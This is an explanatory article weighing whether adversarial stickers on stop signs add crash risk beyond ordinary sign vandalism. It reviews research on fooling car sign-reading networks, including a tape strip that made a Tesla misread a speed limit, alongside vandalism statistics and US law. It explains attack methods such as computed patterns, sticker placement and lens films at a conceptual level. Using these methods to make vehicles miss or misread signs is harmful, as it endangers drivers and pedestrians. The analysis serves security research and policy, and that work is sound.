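# Do adversarial stop signs add risk beyond ordinary sign vandalism?

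## What is an adversarial stop sign, and what should it be compared with?

An adversarial stop sign is a stop sign with stickers or printing in a pattern computed to make a car's camera software miss the sign or mistake it for a different one. People still read it correctly. The best-known examples date from 2017, when researchers at several American universities printed such patterns, fixed them to signs and filmed the results. The subject has drawn attention well beyond computer science, probably because people can easily picture a self-driving car going through a junction without stopping.

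Ordinary vandals steal stop signs, take them down, cover them, paint over them, bend them and shoot at them. None of this involves computation aimed at software, and neither human drivers nor cameras can see a sign that has been removed. The question is how much harm an adversarial sticker could add to what people can already do with a wrench or a can of spray paint. Answering it takes some knowledge of how a car reads a sign, because the sticker affects only that process.

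### From camera image to brakes

Sign reading starts with a camera behind the windshield. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found direct evidence of sign-reading cameras at at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. The camera sends a stream of still images, or frames, to a neural network, which is a program trained on examples. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a survey by Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), distinguishes the network's two tasks. Detection finds where a sign is in the image, and classification identifies which sign it is.

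Some systems run a detector first and pass the cropped rectangle to a separate classifier, while others do both jobs at once. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) uses YOLO v2 for its experiments. This detector lays a 19 by 19 grid over the image and proposes five boxes for each cell. Each box gets a score for containing any object, plus a probability for each of 80 kinds of object. The program discards boxes whose combined score falls below a threshold, so a stop sign can go undetected if its score drops far enough, even if the software doesn't mistake it for something else.

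A single frame rarely determines whether the car stops, though. A tracker links detections from successive frames into one object in one place, which a few misses do not erase. A planner then determines that the car has to stop, and a controller applies the brakes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) modelled this chain in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*. At 30 mph their simulated car needed about 15 metres to brake, so the tracker had to register the sign before that point, and misses closer in made no difference. In their simulations, existing attacks that fooled a detector in as many as 71% of frames never made the car cross the stop line.

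Many production cars have another safeguard called sign memory, which retains a detected sign until the car has passed the sign's position. Wang and colleagues tested four production models by showing each car a sign for one to three seconds, hiding it for up to a minute and then driving past the spot. Three of the four still had the sign in memory. Only two of the four could read stop signs, and only one of those two had sign memory.

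Because of these later steps, per-frame success and system-level success are separate measures. The per-frame success rate is the share of camera images in which an attack fools the detector. An attack succeeds at the system level if it changes what the car displays or does when the sign matters. Most published numbers are per-frame rates.

Cars differ in how they respond to a detected stop sign, and some may only show a symbol on the dashboard. According to Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page of the Model S owner's manual, the car shows a pop-up message, draws a red line on the display at the planned stopping point, and slows down to that line. If no red line appears, the car does not slow. The manual warns that the system may not respond to an intersection hidden from the camera and may detect a stop sign incorrectly. The driver remains responsible throughout, so the feature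 is driver assistance, whereas a driverless car has no human ready to take over.

According to the same manual page, Tesla's feature uses GPS and stored maps as well as the camera. A map may supply a sign that the camera missed, though Tesla admits that even its newest maps leave some signs out. This complicates a common claim, made by Pavlitska and colleagues, that sign reading is especially exposed because only the camera can do it and sensors such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light, cannot correct its errors.

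The step-by-step account is a simplification for the newest cars. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a shift to single networks that take in camera images and output steering and acceleration commands. Tesla made the change in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, and other manufacturers plan supervised systems of this type from 2026. Such a car may have no separate sign reader whose output anyone could check. The sticker experiments described below all tested attacks on stand-alone detectors or classifiers.

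### How a pattern causes an error

Training a network means showing it labelled images and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. An attack keeps the network fixed and adjusts the image instead. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes this as an optimization problem in its classification of attacks on machine learning. The attacker specifies a goal, such as a high score for "speed limit" on a picture of a stop sign, and a measure of how much the picture may differ from the original. The computer then searches for a change that satisfies both. It is less clear why such changes exist. NIST mentions one possible explanation, which is that networks rely on image features that do not match human perception, so a pattern can mislead the network without misleading a person.

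An attacker controls every pixel of an image on a screen, but a camera on the road sees a sign from different distances and angles, in sun and in shade, and a printer never reproduces colours exactly. Most early attempts failed for these reasons. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) overcame these problems by computing one pattern against many photographs of a sign taken under different conditions. It also confined the changes to the sign itself, since an attacker cannot repaint the scenery behind it.

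Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) made two versions of the altered sign. For the poster version, they printed a full-size stop sign with faint changes all over it and laid it over a real one. For the sticker version, they printed only the changed areas, in shapes that resembled graffiti or abstract art, and stuck those to a real sign. The final version of the study, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, describes the changes as "visible, but inconspicuous". The team assumed that people would see the stickers but dismiss them as ordinary graffiti, and left testing this assumption on observers to future work.

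The first tests used classifiers that the researchers had built, not a car. The main one knew 17 common American signs and labelled 91% of its test images correctly. For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed the signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. The classifier labelled the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 cases with the poster or the abstract-art stickers, and in 10 of the 15 with the graffiti stickers. For the drive-by tests, they fixed a smartphone to a car and recorded from about 250 feet away as they approached the sign at no more than 20 mph. The poster fooled the classifier in every sampled frame, and the abstract-art stickers did so in 84.8% of them. The classifier labelled clean signs correctly every time.

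These figures cover only classification, but a car must also find the sign. The researchers cropped each image to the sign by hand, without using a detector. When they later varied the crop at random, the share of images that the main classifier labeled as the intended speed limit fell to 70% on average, although it still misclassified the sign in 90%. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), another group objected that the same signs did not fool two standard detectors. The original team, Eykholt and colleagues, then computed sticker patterns for a detector. These fooled YOLO v2 in 85% of frames in the laboratory and 63.5% outdoors. The team left moving vehicles and real autonomous cars to later work.

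### Kinds of attack

Two distinctions recur throughout the later research, and the first is about what goes wrong. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses the terms that have since become standard. A hiding attack makes the software fail to detect a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it report a sign where people see none. A stop sign that the software reads as a speed limit has elements of both, but at the junction the effect is the same as hiding, since the car has no stop sign to react to. Wang and colleagues point out that a hiding attack against a car with sign memory has to work at every moment when the car might otherwise detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once.

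Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the pattern with full access to the target model. Researchers favour this worst case because a defence that survives it should survive weaker attacks. But a car's sign reader is a closed product, so an attacker without inside access would have to compute the pattern on another model, called the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the one in the car. This is called a transfer attack, and Wang and colleagues consider it the most realistic kind against commercial systems.

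Attacks don't transfer reliably from one detector to another, and laboratory tests can hide this. Eykholt and colleagues tested a poster computed for YOLO v2 on a second detector, Faster R-CNN. Indoors, it fooled both in about 86% of frames. Outdoors, it fooled YOLO v2 in 72.5% of frames and Faster R-CNN in 40.2%. More recently, *The Outline of Deception* (2025) presented a new style of printed pattern, with white-box tests on four sign-reading networks and transfer tests between them.

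### Counting only what the sticker adds

A success rate, even a system-level one, is not yet a risk. The sum that follows is ordinary risk bookkeeping and not a published model of sign tampering:

expected harm = attempts × chance that a vehicle is affected × chance of a crash given that effect × severity of the crash

A vehicle counts as affected if its driver or its software fails to register the duty to stop. One tampered sign meets many vehicles before somebody repairs it, so over the life of the sign the second factor becomes an expected number of affected vehicles and can be well above one. Added risk is then a difference between two such sums:

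added risk = expected harm with adversarial stickers available − expected harm with ordinary vandalism alone

Ordinary vandalism continues whether or not people use adversarial stickers, so it belongs on both sides of the comparison. The added risk depends on which vandals switch methods and who starts tampering with signs because stickers are available.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on this. Suppose ten people in a town each take down one stop sign a year with a wrench. Each missing sign affects 40 vehicles before a crew replaces it, and one in every thousand affected vehicles crashes. That gives 0.4 crashes a year. Now suppose adversarial stickers become available, and assume all crashes are equally severe.

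| What happens | Vehicles affected | Expected crashes | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people use wrenches, as before | 400 | 0.400 | none |
| Four switch to stickers that work as well as removal | 400 | 0.400 | 0 |
| Four switch to stickers that affect 2 vehicles each | 248 | 0.248 | −0.152 |
| Four switch to stickers that stay up longer and affect 60 vehicles each | 480 | 0.480 | +0.080 |
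| All ten keep their wrenches, and two newcomers use stickers that affect 2 vehicles each | 404 | 0.404 | +0.004 |

An attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign instead of removing the sign adds no risk if the two are equally effective. If the sticker is less effective, the switch makes the road safer. This is possible because human drivers still see a stop sign and stop. Stickers add risk only if they work better than removal, last longer, reach victims whom removal would have spared, or attract people who would never have removed a sign. An 84.8% success rate against a home-built classifier is relevant only to the first of these conditions.

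A little evidence on whether attackers would switch comes from phishing, the use of fake websites to collect passwords. NIST recounts a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 that amounted to adversarial examples. None had been made by optimization. The phishers had cropped, masked or blurred their images, which took less effort and evidently worked well enough. Phishers differ from sign vandals in many ways, including the money at stake, but they had far more reason to compute their attacks and still used simple methods.

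## What harm does ordinary sign vandalism already do, and what does the law say?

Nobody has reliably measured the harm from ordinary sign vandalism. The most widely quoted figures for the United States are at least forty years old, and their basis was never made public. A few agencies and researchers have counted damaged signs and found lower rates.

### How often people damage signs

The usual figure for sign vandalism is one sign in ten each year. *How Many Bullet Holes Does It Take to Kill a Sign?*, an information sheet from InTrans, a transportation institute at Iowa State University, applies it to Iowa and introduces it with "it is believed". A shorter version that InTrans published in 2019 states the same ratio as fact. The figure probably did not originate in Iowa, since it also appears, for the whole country, in the Federal Highway Administration's *Manual on Countermeasures for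 Sign Vandalism* (1986), to which InTrans refers its readers. The manual's source for the figure is the agency's own information, listed as "unpublished, undated".

Actual counts are lower. According to the same manual, the US Forest Service found in 1978 that vandals had ruined about 24,000 of its 396,000 signs, or 6%. A field study for North Carolina's transportation department (NCDOT) found that about 2.37% of inspected signs were damaged per year.

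The largest count of vandalized signs comes from Utah. *Prediction of Traffic Sign Vandalism That Obstructs Critical Messages to Drivers* (Khalilikhah and Heaslip, 2017) used a 2012 survey in which a vehicle with cameras and laser sensors recorded more than 97,000 signs on state roads. An operator reviewed the daytime pictures. Almost 7% of the signs had some damage, including fading, rust and dirt. The researchers attributed the damage on 1,500 signs, about 1.5%, to vandals, who had shot, dented or painted them or covered them with stickers. The vandalism rate was 2.15% in rural areas and 0.88% in urban ones.

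This is a snapshot, not a yearly rate, so it leaves out signs that crews had already repaired. It probably also leaves out most thefts, since a stolen sign can't be photographed. Stop and yield signs made up only 32 of the 1,500, but state highways have few of either.

Vandalism of stop signs is much worse on county roads. *Engineering Study for Reducing Sign Vandalism* (Harris, 1992) covers 3,653 incidents reported by five Iowa counties between 1983 and 1987. Stop signs accounted for 710 of them, more than any other type, and 561 of those were on gravel roads. Across all types, 38% of the signs were broken, 34% stolen, 11% shot, 6% pulled out, 2% painted and 1% bent. Most of this damage leaves no readable sign, and paint, the category most similar to a sticker, is rare.

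Some of the damage called vandalism may have been accidental. In Harris's 1990 survey, more than 70% of the Iowa counties that replied said vehicles running over or pulling out posts did the most damage, and a few mentioned farm equipment.

In a telephone survey of 194 Iowa college students that Harris reports, 22% of the men and 5% of the women admitted they had been involved in stealing a traffic sign. The most common reason was that they liked what the sign said and wanted it in their rooms. People who steal signs for this reason would have no reason to switch to adversarial stickers.

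Road agencies still report sign vandalism. WYDOT's *Sign vandalism costs Wyoming taxpayers, compromises highway safety* (2024) lists 476 signs due for replacement in one part of northwestern Wyoming. Vandals had damaged 53 of them, another 55 were missing, and the remaining 368 had worn out. Because these counts cover only signs due for replacement, they do not give a vandalism rate for all signs on the road. Replacing the 108 vandalized and missing signs would cost $13,972, or about $129 each. KFMO's *MoDOT Warns of Rising Road Sign Vandalism in Region, Including Desoto Area* reports a warning from Missouri's transportation department that people had removed or knocked down several stop signs along Highway 21 near De Soto within days.

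National cost figures are even less reliable. InTrans gives $414,300,000 a year but names neither a source nor a method. The Federal Highway Administration's manual gives a range from $50 million to $2 billion. The $2 billion figure came from the Tufnut Works, whose name matches a vandal-resistant sign fastener shown in the manual. It is also about a tenth of the $20 billion that the same source gives as the value of all American signs, so it may be the one-in-ten estimate converted into dollars. A middle figure of nearly $1 billion assumes that signs take 30% of all highway maintenance money, although most state agencies in the survey it is based on reported less than 20%.

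### How many people die

Go! Magazine's *Taking the laughs out of sign vandalism* (2014) reports "an average of two deaths a year" from vandalized or stolen signs in seven states that keep records. It cites no source, and it is unclear whether the figure is for each state or for all seven combined.

The figure of two deaths a year probably comes from a 1981 National Safety Council survey, which the Federal Highway Administration summarizes in its manual. The council asked states how many fatal accidents they attributed directly to sign vandalism. Only seven jurisdictions could answer, and together they knew of 14 in the previous five years. That is 2.8 fatal accidents a year for all seven combined, or an average of 0.4 each. Over the full five years, the average was two per jurisdiction, so somebody may have mistaken a five-year figure for a yearly one. Two deaths a year is roughly right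 as a total, if a little low, but about five times too high as a figure for each state.

Neither reading gives a national death toll, because none of the other states that replied had any information. The count is also of accidents rather than deaths, and one accident can kill several people. The manual lists 13 crashes to which vandalism contributed, 12 of them fatal, killing 21 people in all. In nine of the 13, the stop sign was missing or stolen, and in another, somebody had painted it. The worst crash killed five people in Franklin, West Virginia.

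### The Hillsborough County case

The best-known deaths linked to sign vandalism happened in Hillsborough County, Florida, shortly before midnight on February 7, 1996. Three 18-year-olds drove into a rural intersection without stopping, and a truck with the right of way hit their car and killed them all. Investigators found the stop sign on the ground nearby. They had heard rumours about local sign thieves and questioned three young housemates, who admitted taking about 20 signs in the area but denied touching this one. In May 1997 a jury convicted the housemates of manslaughter and grand theft. The judge sentenced each to thirty years, suspended after fifteen.

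The manslaughter case in *Miller v. State* (2001) depended on when the defendants had taken the signs. They said they had done so days before the crash, but trial testimony had the stop sign still standing the day before it. Only one witness, a friend of the defendants, dated the thefts to the day before the crash, testifying, "I believe they said the day before." The prosecutor twice told the jury that the friend was "relatively certain". The Florida District Court of Appeal held that this misquotation, together with the prosecutor's use of a deputy's remarks on body language, had undermined the verdict. It reversed the convictions and ordered a new trial. One of the three judges thought the evidence was too weak to put to a jury at all.

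Prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges in May 2001 without a new trial, according to the National Registry of Exonerations, and the court dismissed the theft convictions after the three had completed community service. By then the friend had testified that he had lied under a threat from the prosecutor, which she denied. Several other witnesses had testified that the sign was down days before the crash. At the trial, a driver had said that he saw a truck backing towards the sign the day before the crash and found the sign on the ground when he returned after lunch. The witnesses disagreed about when the sign fell, and nobody has established who or what brought it down.

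Thirteen years after the reversal, Go! Magazine nonetheless opened an article with this crash as a case of vandalism, and mentioned the convictions but not the reversal. The crash shows what can happen at a junction without its stop sign, but it is not a proven case of death by vandalism.

### How long a stop sign stays missing

Many agencies treat stop sign repairs as emergencies. Anne Arundel County in Maryland promises a crew within two hours, day or night. In Utah, Box Elder County's *Emergency Response Program* sets an eight-hour limit for top-priority signs, and county staff call a sheriff to control the spot if it is dangerous in the meantime. Cincinnati's crews respond within a day, according to the city's *Street Sign* page. New York City's transportation department took an average of 1.5 business days to repair priority regulatory signs in fiscal 2025, against a target of three.

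All of these times are measured from when somebody reports the sign, and people often don't report it. At least 11 witnesses at the Hillsborough trial had noticed the fallen sign in the 24 hours before the crash without reporting it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *For Fallen Stop Sign, Vandals Face Life*. One of them said he and his colleagues had gone back to work and "got busy". Routine inspections could take a long time to find an unreported sign. WYDOT's district in northwestern Wyoming, for example, inspects about a third of its signs each year.

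A missing stop sign on a busy city street is therefore probably replaced within a few hours to a few days. On a gravel road, replacement could take much longer, though fewer cars would pass in the meantime. No agency appears to publish the time from damage to repair, which is needed to compare ordinary vandalism with adversarial signs.

Agencies also have a legal reason to fix signs quickly. Once a government has put up a sign, American courts generally expect it to keep the sign in reasonable repair, and it may have to pay damages if it doesn't. The Federal Highway Administration describes a Michigan case in which a county road commission failed to replace a missing stop sign and settled for more than $100,000. In the National Safety Council's survey, 17 of the 31 responding states reported lawsuits over crashes caused by sign vandalism, and one state reported more than 300 claims.

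### Which laws cover a sticker

American traffic law is mostly state law, but many states follow a model text called the Uniform Vehicle Code. Section 11-206 of the code forbids anyone without lawful authority to "alter, twist, deface, injure, knock down, remove or interfere with the effective operation" of an official traffic control device. When the Federal Highway Administration compared state laws for its 1986 manual, most states had similar provisions, though few had adopted the words about effective operation.

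Those missing words describe a hiding attack better than any of the others, because the attacker leaves the sign standing and legible but stops it from working for some of its readers. A prosecutor would hardly need them, though, since putting stickers on a stop sign alters it, whatever the pattern, and most people would say it defaces the sign as well. California's law, as the manual summarizes it, also covers attaching any material or substance to a sign, so it would apply even if a defendant argued that a sign every human driver can still read is not defaced.

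In Iowa, for example, section 321.260 of the state code, as Harris reprinted it in 1992, made it a serious misdemeanor to "willfully and intentionally" alter, deface, injure, knock down or remove an official device. The maximum penalty was a $1,000 fine and a year in jail, and the offender also had to pay for the damage. Unauthorized possession of a sign was also a serious misdemeanor.

Courts have not always imposed the penalties the law allows. Harris describes an organization caught with about 40 signs and traffic devices, which faced up to $40,000 in possession charges and a felony theft charge. It agreed to a $2,000 fine and 200 hours of community service, and the judge later suspended the fine.

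Florida's theft statute, as the appeals court quoted it in the Hillsborough case, covers a person who "knowingly obtains or uses, or endeavors to obtain or use, the property of another". Someone who puts a sticker on a sign takes nothing, so neither theft nor unlawful possession fits. That person may therefore face fewer charges than someone who steals the sign, even though the sticker is meant to do more harm.

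Some states have set special penalties for sign tampering that kills someone. The manual lists two to 30 years in prison for South Carolina, while a 1976 Wisconsin law set a maximum of two years and a $10,000 fine. Florida's prosecutors used the general law of manslaughter by culpable negligence, and the appeals court let a jury decide whether the missing sign had caused the deaths. Intent would be easier to prove with an adversarial sticker, because its pattern is designed to fool a car's software. But it would be harder to prove that the sticker caused the death. The prosecution would have to show that the car missed the sign because of the sticker, and that neither the driver nor another part of the system should have prevented the crash.

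An appearing attack need not touch an official sign, so the ban on tampering may not apply. States have separate rules against imitation signs. For example, Section 21465 of the California Vehicle Code bans unofficial signs or markings in view of a highway if they imitate or resemble an official device, attempt to direct traffic, or hide an official device from view. This rule clearly covers a fake stop sign that people can recognize. It is less clear how a court would treat a print that only software detects as a stop sign, because legislators wrote "resemble" with human drivers in mind. The ban on attempting to direct traffic might fit better.

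### Is it also computer crime?

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) applied the Act to hypothetical attacks on machine-learning systems and found it "unclear" whether they counted as hacking. Three of the paper's five authors had worked on the 2017 sticker experiments.

Hacking law is hard to apply to adversarial signs because it was developed to deal with unauthorized access to protected computers. A person who puts a sticker on a sign never logs in to the car or touches its computer, and the car's own camera photographs the pattern. But Calo and colleagues point out that Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act broadly and that courts have read it expansively. The act also punishes anyone who knowingly transmits information and thereby intentionally damages a protected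 computer without authorization, and it defines damage to include impairing the integrity of a system. A prosecutor could argue that a printed pattern is transmitted information and a misread sign is damage, while a defence lawyer could answer that the car's computer worked exactly as built.

Calo and colleagues see problems whether or not tricking a machine counts as hacking. If it does, the law might also cover people who wear makeup to defeat facial recognition, which uses similar technical principles for a purpose many would defend. Researchers who test whether a car can be fooled could also face prosecution. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and the CFAA*, Schneier summarizes a 2020 paper he co-wrote, which warns that testing the security of any operational system may violate the act. If tricking a machine doesn't count as hacking, some dangerous conduct may go unpunished and manufacturers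 have less reason to guard against it. Calo and colleagues argue that a company that fails to anticipate such tricks is as irresponsible as one with inadequate security in general.

State law already makes it a crime to put a sticker on a public stop sign, so the dispute over whether the hacking statute applies mainly affects the charges and the possible sentence. The dispute matters more for a print on private property that no human driver would mistake for a sign. If the rules against imitation signs don't cover such a print and nobody is hurt, the hacking statute may be one of the few criminal laws prosecutors could try.

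## Why would an attacker not simply remove, cover or paint the sign?

For most purposes, an attacker would simply remove, cover or paint the sign. Knocking over a stop sign takes no knowledge of software, and it works on both human drivers and cameras. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) used this observation in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* to argue about what machine-learning researchers should study.

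### The argument from the fallen sign

Gilmer and colleagues were criticizing a large group of papers on defences. In well over fifty of them, researchers assumed that an attacker starts with a randomly chosen image and may change its pixels only slightly. A defence works if the software still labels the changed image correctly. Many of the papers cited security as their motive, and the stop sign was perhaps the most common example. The objection can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

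1. The attacker wants self-driving cars to crash at an intersection that has a stop sign.
2. Nothing restricts this attacker to small changes. Stickers, scratches and any other defacement of the sign or its surroundings will do.
3. Bagging the sign, knocking it over or covering much of it with a picture of another sign takes less effort and skill than computing a pattern.
4. Self-driving cars have to be safe at intersections with missing or undetected signs anyway, because wind blows signs over, some intersections lack a sign they should have, and no detector is perfect.

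Conclusion: the stop sign is a weak reason for building defences against small changes.

Attackers can clearly make large changes to a sign. Gilmer and colleagues called even the 2017 stickers "far from subtle", and the stickers fit the usual rules only if one counts how many pixels change and ignores how much each one changes. A defence against faint changes across a whole image might not stop such stickers. Many such defences also increase errors on unaltered images, so a car might miss more ordinary stop signs to gain protection against an attack that nobody needs to use.

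Crude methods are also more reliable. Gilmer and colleagues include a photograph of a fallen sign and describe this attack as "100% successful" in tricking the software. This slightly overstates the result, because software that reports no sign where none stands is correct, and a car with the sign on its map may stop anyway. Still, distance, angle and light make no difference to a fallen sign, and they are the main difficulties for a printed pattern. When Wang and colleagues tested 30 combinations of computed hiding attack, sign type and production car, 28 had no effect.

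Covering a sign is slightly less certain to work than knocking it down. *REAP* (2022), a benchmark of patch attacks on traffic signs, tested computed patches that covered entire signs. The patches fooled most of the detectors more than 99% of the time, but they fooled one detector, which had been trained to resist attacks, only 66% of the time on average. That detector may have recognized the signs by their outlines. The researchers also suspected that a better attack would have been more effective.

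Designers have to make cars that cope with missing signs, but they may not have succeeded. This requirement also applies better to a hidden sign than to a misread one. A car that sees no sign at a junction may still slow down for crossing traffic. If it reads the stop sign as a 45 mph limit, it misses the instruction to stop and gets a false one as well.

### Weak motive or no added risk?

Gilmer and colleagues' conclusion is about which defences deserve research, and it would hold even if a few attackers had good reasons to use stickers. They do not claim that the photograph of the fallen sign proves adversarial stickers add no risk.

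The stronger claim also requires that no attacker has reason to prefer stickers to removing the sign, and that stickers attract no new vandals. The argument supports neither point, because it covers only attackers who want crashes and don't care which drivers miss the sign.

Goodfellow also recorded a partial disagreement in the paper. In his view, how much an error matters for security depends on whether attackers can find it easily, repeat it reliably and exploit it in many different models. A pattern that met all these conditions would deserve attention even if most vandals preferred to remove the sign. He also defended research on small changes as basic science that might later become useful for security.

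### When a less visible change is worth more

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attack would make sense only if nobody could see the change, and found none. But they accept that a less noticeable change may give the attacker "better deniability" and may go undetected for longer.

Deniability matters only if investigators have a suspect, and even then a sticker is not clearly better than removing the sign. A sign can fall for many innocent reasons, and nobody ever established the cause in the Hillsborough County case, but an expert who examined a computed pattern would find no innocent explanation for it. A sticker offers better deniability than a bag or a coat of paint only as long as investigators take it for ordinary graffiti.

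An attacker gains from a sticker's longer life only if road crews repair cruder damage quickly, the sticker goes unnoticed for much longer, and enough vulnerable cars pass in the meantime. An example with invented numbers shows how demanding these conditions are. Suppose 1,000 vehicles a day use a junction where the stop sign has been removed, and 5% of them fail to stop because it is missing. If a crew replaces the sign after one day, removal has affected 50 vehicles. Suppose also that 20 of the 1,000 vehicles rely on a camera to read the sign, and a sticker fools one in ten of those. The sticker then affects two vehicles a day, so it must stay up for 25 days to match the removal. On a remote road, where a missing sign may go unreported for weeks, it would have to stay up even longer.

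Whether people actually overlook such stickers is a question for separate evidence. Both of these advantages come from being inconspicuous, and a pattern does not need to be computed to be inconspicuous. A scrap of tape may attract less attention than a set of printed shapes. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about licence plates. A driver who wants to defeat a traffic camera has some reason to keep the plate looking normal in case the police stop the car, but could use something that looks like mud.

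### Do plain alterations work as well?

Removing or covering a stop sign hides it from people as well as cars. An attacker who wants people to keep reading the sign could instead use a computed sticker, plain tape or a blank sticker. If tape or a blank sticker fools cars equally well, computing a pattern adds no risk, and the attack is a form of ordinary vandalism that has been possible since cars began recognizing signs.

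The best evidence for plain alterations comes from *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by the security company McAfee. It describes 18 months of work that began with computed stickers. The researchers first made a classifier connected to a webcam misclassify a stop sign as an "added lane" sign. They then switched to speed limit signs because, by their account, cars did not yet use stop signs to control features such as braking.

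The researchers tested a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye. Four computed stickers made the car read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers then removed stickers to find out when the attack would stop working, but it still worked with a single short strip of black tape. Many people who saw the sign did not realize that anyone had altered it.

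With the cruise control set to follow the detected limit, the misreading also made the car begin to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it got there. This happened only on the first version of the feature, and only if the driver had switched it on in a particular way. In testing that McAfee called "very limited", a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera did not appear to make the same mistake. Tesla's newest cars at the time no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not seem to read signs at all.

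Mobileye replied that the same alteration could fool human drivers, as Beene (2020) reported in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*. That is a fair point, and it limits what we can learn about stop signs from the test. The tape made the sign ambiguous by making one digit look more like another. A stop sign has no digits, and its shape and colour are unlike those of any other common American sign, so one strip of tape can't turn it into a different valid sign.

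McAfee's laboratory results also differ from its results on the road. The webcam classifier still read signs correctly when the researchers blocked part of them or put stickers in random places. It failed only when the stickers had the right colours, sizes and positions, which had to be computed. The researchers arrived at the tape that fooled the older production camera by simplifying a computed attack, but somebody repeating it would not need to compute anything.

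Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, tested plain stickers by digitally adding one or two black or white rectangles to three Street View pictures, of a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign. They targeted LISA-CNN, a research classifier of the same type as the main one in the 2017 sticker experiments. It labelled all three unaltered pictures correctly, with confidence scores between 77% and 89%.

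The stickers had to be in the same place on all three signs. Etim and Szefer tried six combinations of sticker colour and number on each sign, and the classifier got 16 of the 18 results wrong. Both correct results were for the yield sign. The classifier misread the stop sign all six times, five times as a pedestrian crossing sign and once as a 25 mph limit. Its confidence in these wrong answers ranged from 26% to 87%.

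These stickers looked plain, but a program had searched every available position for the one that produced the most confident errors at each size. The attack therefore still needed a computer and repeated access to a classifier. The search must also have shown how often a sticker in an arbitrary position worked, but the published tables give only the best results. A vandal who puts a black rectangle on a sign without such a search has no reason to expect the same success. Larger black stickers generally worked better, which the researchers attributed to their covering more of the sign. The test used three pictures and one classifier, with no camera, no moving car and no detector that first had to find the sign.

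### What a proper control would measure

A sticker can cause an error just by covering part of the sign. To find out how much the computed pattern contributes, researchers need to compare a sticker that has it with a plain or randomly patterned sticker of the same size in the same place. A test on a clean sign shows only that the software works when nothing covers the sign.

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, compared computed patterns with a plain covering when measuring success. They first put a plain grey square on each picture and kept only the pictures in which the software still found its target. The conditional success rate is the share of those pictures in which the computed pattern makes the software fail.

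Suppose a detector finds the sign in all of 100 clean pictures. A grey square hides the sign from it in 30 of them, and a computed pattern hides the sign in 65, including the same 30, so the pattern's raw success rate is 65%. Of the 70 pictures where the detector still finds the sign despite the grey square, the pattern hides it in 35, so the conditional rate is 50%. Subtracting the grey square's raw rate from the pattern's would give 35 percentage points, which Liang and colleagues consider too low when the grey square alone causes many failures.

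The researchers tested patches on people's clothing, not on signs. Across 11 models, the conditional rate ranged from 9.2% to 78.3% on pictures similar to those used to compute the patches. The computed patches clearly had an effect that covering alone did not, though its size depended heavily on the model. These conditions favoured the attacker, because the researchers had full access to every model and added the patches digitally.

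The most informative comparison involving stop signs comes from an attack on the camera rather than the sign. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) placed printed transparent film over the lens of a webcam filming driving videos on a screen. A computed pattern of coloured blobs made the detector miss 42% of stop signs, while the same number of blobs with random positions and colours made it miss 21%. Two plain films, each in a single colour, made it miss 93% and 99%.

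The plain films also hid more than 80% of the other objects. With the computed pattern, the detector missed only 22% of them, about the same as with random blobs. Computation made the attack more selective, but an attacker who only wanted the car to miss stop signs would have done better without it. In a separate demonstration, Zolfi and colleagues hid a stop sign from a Tesla Model X with plain coloured film. These attacks require access to the victim's car, and someone with that access could sabotage it in other ways.

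On research models, a sticker's position can matter as much as its pattern. Eykholt and colleagues noticed this in 2017 and used a preliminary computation to find weak areas of the sign. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) reused the published positions for stop signs and computed only new colours for the stickers. The attack performed poorly until the computation also searched for new positions. This fits McAfee's finding that randomly placed stickers failed against its laboratory classifier.

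Other tests don't show how much the computation contributed. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) drove a production car past speed-limit signs with computed alterations, and about 40% of the signs they had selected for printing fooled it. They compared these only with clean signs, so random smudges of similar size and contrast might also have fooled the car in some of those cases, particularly since the team had aimed for changes that resembled natural wear.

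No survey appears to have counted how many attack papers lack a plain or random control. Of the tests on signs or lenses described here, four report their comparisons, and two of those lack such a control. Morgulis and colleagues used only clean signs for comparison, and Etim and Szefer did not report random placement. Zolfi and colleagues included both random and plain films, and McAfee tried random stickers on its laboratory classifier. None of the four compared a computed sticker with a plain one on a stop sign in front of a production car, the comparison that matters most for added risk.

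### The answer depends on the goal

An attacker who wants cars to brake for no reason can display an ordinary stop sign, which is even simpler than using tape. Gilmer and colleagues note that shops already sell shirts with road signs printed on them, so cars have to cope with misplaced signs even if nobody means any harm. Computation could help only by disguising the sign, so that software detects a stop sign where people see something else.

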